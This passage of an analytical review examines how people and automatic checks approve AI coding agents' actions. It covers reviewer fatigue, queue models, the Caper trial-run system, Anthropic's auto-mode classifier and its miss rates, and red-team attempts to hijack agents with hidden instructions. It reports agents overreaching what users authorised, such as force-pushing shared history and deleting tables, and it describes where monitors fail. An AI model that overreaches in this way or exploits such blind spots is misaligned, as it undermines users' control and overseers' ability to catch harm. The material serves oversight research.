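Assigning the batch together can catch more dangerous actions than assigning each case as it arrives, because the best reviewer for one case may be needed more for another. Suppose two reviewers can each review one more action. The first would catch a dangerous deletion 90% of the time and a leaked key 80% of the time. The second would catch the deletion 80% of the time and the leaked key 30% of the time. If the deletion arrives first and goes to the first reviewer, the second gets the leaked key, and together they catch 1.2 of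 the two dangers on average. Swapping the cases raises that to 1.6.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on applications to open bank accounts, just over 1% of which were fraudulent. A separate model flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF divided these among nine synthetic fraud analysts and an automatic classifier. In the central scenarios, a missed fraud cost about 17 times as much as a rejected honest customer. DeCCaF cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In five of six scenarios, it did significantly better than the main rival method, which assigns cases one at a time.

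In the sixth, it did no better than assigning cases at random. The analysts' false alarms carried a very small penalty there, and the model for predicting which analyst would be right did worse than chance. Matching cases to reviewers helps little if the team can't predict which reviewers are good at which cases.

DeCCaF treats capacity as a fixed number of cases per day or shift. It assumes that an analyst judges the last of those cases as well as the first, and the solver can't assign any more. Turan's model sets no limit on the number of prompts, but the reviewer's judgement gets worse as they accumulate. Alves and colleagues also fixed in advance how many cases each analyst would receive, so their results don't show how much a guard should escalate. A developer working alone also has nobody to share the prompts with.

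They raise a fairness problem that an organisation would soon run into. If the best reviewer gets the hardest cases, her error rate goes up and she may look worse than her colleagues. They suggest giving every reviewer some randomly chosen cases and judging them on those. A guard could also use these cases to check whether a reviewer's accuracy had changed since the system last estimated it.

### Reviewers as a queue

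Several papers from 2026 let the escalation threshold depend on how busy the reviewers are. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model them as a queue, like callers waiting for a bank's staff. Every escalated case delays those behind it. They prove that a case should go to a person only when the expected cost of handling it automatically exceeds

the direct cost of a review + the future cost of one more case in the queue.

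This has the same form as the threshold with D above, except that the second term is the harm from delay instead of the harm from reviewer fatigue. That harm grows with the backlog, so the best threshold rises as the queue gets longer, and cases that a person would have reviewed when the queue was short go through automatically. If the automatic decisions become less accurate, the threshold should usually fall, provided that the added risk outweighs the added congestion.

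Wang and Rachev also identify a point beyond which no threshold works. Suppose four reviewers can each handle 30 cases an hour, and an organisation's safety standard requires a person to see at least 150 cases an hour. The backlog then grows by at least 30 cases every hour. The organisation has to hire more people, slow the agents down or accept a lower standard.

In this model, reviewers always give good answers, however long the queue. That assumption may suit a department that is allowed to fall behind, but users of coding agents can also clear a backlog by approving everything in it. This is harder for a manager to notice than a growing queue, because a reviewer who has stopped reading causes no delay.

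*Queue & AI* (2026) models how long a reviewer should spend on each case. In its model, longer checks catch more errors, but some errors escape no matter how long the reviewer looks. The best policy is to skip cases below a risk threshold and, above it, to spend time that grows as the logarithm of the risk. The threshold rises when the reviewer's time is valued more highly. With approval prompts, the reviewer decides how long to look, so a guard could at most encourage longer checks of riskier actions, for instance by showing more detail for them.

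### Methods that follow the reviewer

A system can also track a reviewer's performance without assuming that it follows a particular curve. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers experts who come and go and whose accuracy and cost may change in any way. The system learns only from the option it chose, so it never finds out what an expert would have said about a case it handled itself. But the theory requires the changes in experts to be fixed before the system makes its random choices, and a reviewer who tires because the guard keeps asking breaks that condition.

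Mou and colleagues come closest to testing on people. They trained systems to share image labelling with a simulated person whose accuracy followed the record of a real annotator. For three annotators, a system that allowed for drift was 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points more accurate than one that ignored it. When they replayed the 200 answers each annotator had actually given, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last was too small to distinguish from chance.

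Most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern of decline. When the system got no feedback on whether the person's recent answers were right, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points. A simpler version, with a separate deferral rule for each position in the sequence, did about as well as the one that tracked the person's record. Feedback helped more when the person departed from the pattern the system had learned.

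A team that can't verify its reviewers' answers might still get much of the benefit from a schedule of thresholds if it has measured how their catch rate usually changes over a session. It could use one threshold for the first twenty prompts, for example, and another for the next twenty.

But Mou and colleagues' annotators had labelled all 200 images before any system decided which ones to send them. Their accuracy on the 150th image reflects the effect of labelling the 149 before it, and the recording doesn't show how accurate they would have been if a guard had spared them half of those. A timetable fitted to reviewers who answer every prompt could therefore raise the threshold more than necessary once it starts to reduce their workload.

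## Which changes to the review itself help, and when should an automatic check replace it?

The most promising change is to show reviewers what a command would do, although nobody has tested the fullest version of this on people. In Anthropic's test, reviewers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and breaks and extra reviewers add little when the catch rate starts that low. An automatic check stopped 89% in the same test, a good argument for letting such a check handle routine approvals. The argument is weaker when the user's instructions are vague, because an independent test found that the check then let most unauthorised actions through.

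### Breaks, rotation and varied prompts

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that spread long or high-stakes work over several people. They didn't measure how any of these affect people who approve agent actions.

Anthropic's figures show the most a break could achieve. If the whole fall from 17% to 5% came from individual testers getting worse, and a break reversed it completely, the testers would have caught 17% throughout, or about 179 of the 1,053 commands instead of 143. They would still have missed the other 874.

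Rotating reviewers has the same limit and an added drawback, since a colleague who takes over doesn't know what the developer asked the agent to do. Shifts are more useful when an agent runs overnight and nobody would otherwise be there to answer.

There is better evidence for varied prompts, which slowed habituation in the phone experiment by Vance and colleagues, though that experiment didn't test how well people judged the requests. A guard could use an unusual prompt design only for actions with high risk scores, but a dangerous action with a low score would then appear in an ordinary prompt and look safer than it is.

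Mitchell and colleagues also suggest interrupting high-stakes approvals with a question, such as what assumption the approval depends on. This makes it harder to approve by reflex, but a developer who saw the question sixty times in a morning would soon have a stock answer. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to stop them relying too heavily on AI.

### Showing what a command does

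Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts make an action's consequences clearer, including whether anyone can undo it. The explanation has to be short, since only 48% of practitioners in their survey said they read permission requests carefully, while 34% said they skimmed them and 25% said they focused on the command or title. For `rm -rf build`, a useful prompt might open with "deletes the only copy of signing.key".

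Some evidence suggests that changing the prompt helps people review requests. In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers caught more unsafe requests when the prompt showed more of the context. Wang and colleagues point to browser security warnings, which most users once ignored. Users complied much more often after designers simplified the wording, showed fewer warnings and made the safe choice automatic. Because these changes were made together, we can't tell how much the wording contributed.

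The guard also needs a reliable source for the statement. An agent's own description is a poor one, and 63% of Salerno's respondents had doubts about whether agents do what they claim. *Shall We Approve?* presents Caper, a system that runs the command first to see what it does. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated working environment, cuts off the network and runs the command there. It records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted, and condenses this into a short report. A language model reads the report and decides whether to allow the command. If the model allows it, Caper keeps the results; otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

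The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command ran a tool that deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The table shows how the same model performed when given different information.

| What the model saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
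| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

With predictions, the model blocked more harmful commands, but it still blocked most of the harmless ones. It could tell harmful commands from their harmless twins only when it was given the observed effects.

A weaker model gained less. Given the observed effects, it blocked 5% of the safe twins instead of 54%, but the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 25% to 33%. A hurried developer might also be reassured by a tidy report and miss what it contains.

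A trial run has limits. Caper can restore deleted files but can't retrieve a password sent over the network, so it blocks connections during the trial. A malicious tool could also detect the trial and do nothing harmful until it ends.

A guard may not need to ask before taking an action it can undo. Yan suggests a short countdown for such actions, during which the user can cancel. This saves a click, but silence counts as consent, so a user who has stopped paying attention approves every such action.

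### A second reviewer

Suppose every command goes to n reviewers, any of whom can veto it. If each catches a share c of the dangerous commands and their mistakes are independent, together they catch

1 − (1 − c)ⁿ.

With the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's test and an assumed false-alarm rate of 3% per person, this gives:

| Reviewers | Dangerous commands caught | Harmless commands vetoed |
|---|---|---|
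| 1 | 14% | 3% |
| 2 | 25% | 6% |
| 5 | 52% | 14% |
| 16 | 90% | 39% |

It takes sixteen reviewers to match the automatic check's 89%. All sixteen would have to read every harmless command, and together they would veto more than a third of them.

Real reviewers would do worse than this because they tend to miss the same things. Yan's counts for each action give a rough estimate of how much worse. The 34 people who decided on every action approved 40% of the requests that went beyond the task. If their mistakes were independent, five of them would all approve such a request only about 1% of the time. But 30 of the 34 approved the unrequested call to the airport, so five people picked at random from the group would all approve it about half the time. Averaged over the seven unauthorised actions, all five would approve about 7.5% of the time, roughly seven times the rate expected if their mistakes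 were independent.

Reviewers share blind spots partly because they read the same text, so a command like `make clean && make` can fool them all. They may also work on the same team, face the same deadline, and be used to prompts that are nearly always harmless. Each may look less closely because someone else is also checking. A team can reduce that last problem by hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second. It can also choose reviewers who know different things, such as a developer and a database administrator, since a second developer would probably miss what the first one missed.

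### Deciding in advance

A user can also avoid prompts by deciding beforehand what the agent may do. Yan's full experiment, in August 2026, compared this approach with two other designs. All 113 participants supervised the same 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, which Yan calls overreach.

One group, the 34 people already described, approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model had decided beforehand which actions needed the user's approval. The third group wrote a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

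| | Approve every action (34 people) | Model decides what to ask (44) | Standing rules (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment for the actions and their order, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-filtered design, though that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules led to fewer prompts, but the time saved was too small to distinguish from chance. Required work mostly went ahead in all three groups.

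Few people wrote reckless rules. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran, 133 ran because people later approved the prompts that "ask" rules produced, and the other 15 ran under "allow" rules. Every request for private data in the simulated day was overreach, so "never" would have blocked no legitimate requests there, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask".

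The number of prompts can't explain why people with standing rules approved so much more, because the model-filtered group saw about as many and approved far less. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already dealt with the danger. Yan's data can't confirm this, and people in all three groups said they felt in control.

The model-filtered group's result should also worry anyone building a guard that escalates. The model sent all seven overreaching actions to the user, but users approved nearly half of them. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all seven, along with three of the eleven actions the task required.

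However, overreach isn't always harmful. One of the seven actions added $12 of travel insurance, and a user who approved it may have wanted the insurance. The money was also imaginary, so people may have spent it more freely than their own.

### How Anthropic's automatic check works

Claude Code's auto mode takes the user out of most of these decisions. In the design Anthropic described in March 2026, read-only tools run without a check. So do edits to files inside the project, because developers can review them through version control. Shell commands and most other actions go to a language model, which judges them in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the first stage flags an action, the second reasons through the case and makes the final decision.

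The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the second stage brought this down to 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

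With only 52 cases, the 95% interval around that 17% runs from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which the check may be worse at catching.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had authorized the action. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change). The agent force-pushes, which overwrites the shared history, and the check treats that request as consent to the overwrite.

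Anthropic's test with 1,053 people also shows how little a human reviewer would have added to the automatic check. The check blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed, or 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The commands that the check missed were evidently harder for people to catch too. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

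Among real sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work.

### Tests by other people

All of those figures come from the company that sells the product. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the first independent test in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the target, reach or risk of the work was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous ones.

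This is partly because 37% of the actions were edits inside the project, which the check never examined. When the agent couldn't use the expected command, it often got the same result by editing a file. But the check also missed 70% of the dangerous actions it did examine, and it blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose tasks that were deliberately ambiguous. Their test also dates from April 2026, before Anthropic announced improvements to the check. Their result still shows that a single error rate can't describe a check used on very different kinds of work.

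The false alarms also affect the reviewer, because three blocks in a row or 20 in a session bring back manual approval. Reaching 20 blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, but only about 63 at a rate of 32%. A developer who gives vague instructions could therefore soon be approving actions manually again.

*Shall We Approve?* tested auto mode on 682 tasks in which carelessly doing what the user asked would cause harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of them, compared with 19.7% when an agent ran with no approval. Replacing the built-in check with Caper, inside the same Claude Code software, lowered the rate to 10.0%. But the researchers ran auto mode's check on an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's, so the results are better evidence about judging commands by their text than about the product people use.

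Anthropic also paid for outside tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the check with synthetic cases. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the check, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents with hidden instructions and never succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But those attacks had worked only 0.09% of the time on Anthropic's latest models without the check, so the check had very little to prevent.

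### Should the check replace routine approval?

Whether an automatic check should replace human review depends on how it compares with the review people actually do. Anthropic's testers did far worse than its automatic check, especially late in a session. The check also avoids interrupting the developer.

Wang and colleagues disagree, arguing that a user's instructions leave out things that no model can infer, however capable it becomes. For example, if the developer never mentioned the signing key in the build directory, a better model still can't infer whether she has a copy. They also argue that using one language model to guard another is circular, because the text that deceives the agent may also deceive the guard.

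The argument about intent is the stronger of the two, and Anthropic's account of its misses supports it. But it shows only that the user has to supply the missing information. She could do that when she sets the task, and Wang and colleagues themselves suggest having the system look for ambiguities and ask about them before the agent starts. They cite a study in which letting agents ask clarifying questions raised task success by up to 74%, though this figure doesn't show whether such questions also prevent harm.

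Anthropic partly answers the charge of circularity by hiding files and web pages from the checking model, so an attacker has to persuade the agent to propose a harmful action that still looks authorised. A subtler weakness is that every user has the same check. An attacker who finds a command it allows can use that command against all of them, whereas human reviewers differ somewhat in what they miss.

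This suggests using an automatic check to identify destructive commands, which people do badly when prompts are frequent. When the instructions don't clearly cover such a command, the check can prompt the user for something only they can answer, such as whether "clean up" was meant to include overwriting the shared history. Yan's results suggest that people may say yes too readily even then.

Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of critical infrastructure. In August it still recommended that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers depend on, even though it had just found that people were poor at catching dangerous commands. The first section's cost rule helps to explain this recommendation. If a disaster is as bad as 5,000 prompts, asking a reviewer who catches only 5% of dangerous actions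 is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 1 in 250. Production changes are also fewer, and a person may read five prompts a week more carefully than fifty an hour, though nobody has measured this for agent actions.

For production systems, both a person and the automatic check should review the action. For routine commands in a project with good backups, the evidence favours using the automatic check alone.

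### Fewer and larger decisions

An agent can also ask a person to review a whole plan or a finished piece of work. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, so they evidently engage with the plans. Nobody has measured how many dangerous steps they catch.

The main doubt about reviewing a plan is that it may not show the danger. In one case in *Shall We Approve?*, the user asked the agent to update a database with the command `make migrate`, which also deleted three tables. The plan "run the migration" would have been accurate but given the reviewer no warning of the deletions. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do.

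Reviewing plans instead of single commands may not help if the plans leave out most of the dangerous steps. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer catches 40% of the dangerous steps that a plan reveals, about three times the rate that Anthropic found for single commands. If plans reveal only a third of the dangerous steps, the reviewer catches about 13% of them overall, which is no better than reviewing single commands.

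Reviewing finished work avoids this problem, because the changes are there to inspect. In the closest measurement, by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 39% of the silent defects in an agent's code. Late review also can't reverse everything. *Shall We Approve?* tested a system that lets commands run and then shows the agent a summary of its file changes so it can undo them. On tasks that included leaks, this system did slightly worse than no approval at all, with harm in 21.2% of cases, partly because nobody can take back a password once an agent has sent it.

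Asking people to confirm at a few points during the task is a compromise. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred this to a single confirmation at the end, but people's accuracy at such checkpoints is still unknown.

### What European law requires

Some organisations will have to keep people in charge regardless of error rates. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, resist the habit of trusting the machine, interpret its output, and intervene, override or reverse it. Many systems used in hiring and credit scoring are high-risk. An organisation that used an agent to screen job applicants could well fall under the rule, but running shell commands doesn't by itself make a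 coding agent high-risk.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't require a person to approve every action. It requires a second reviewer only when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data. Two competent people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities. The checks should be separate because a second person who has already seen the first one's answer adds much less.
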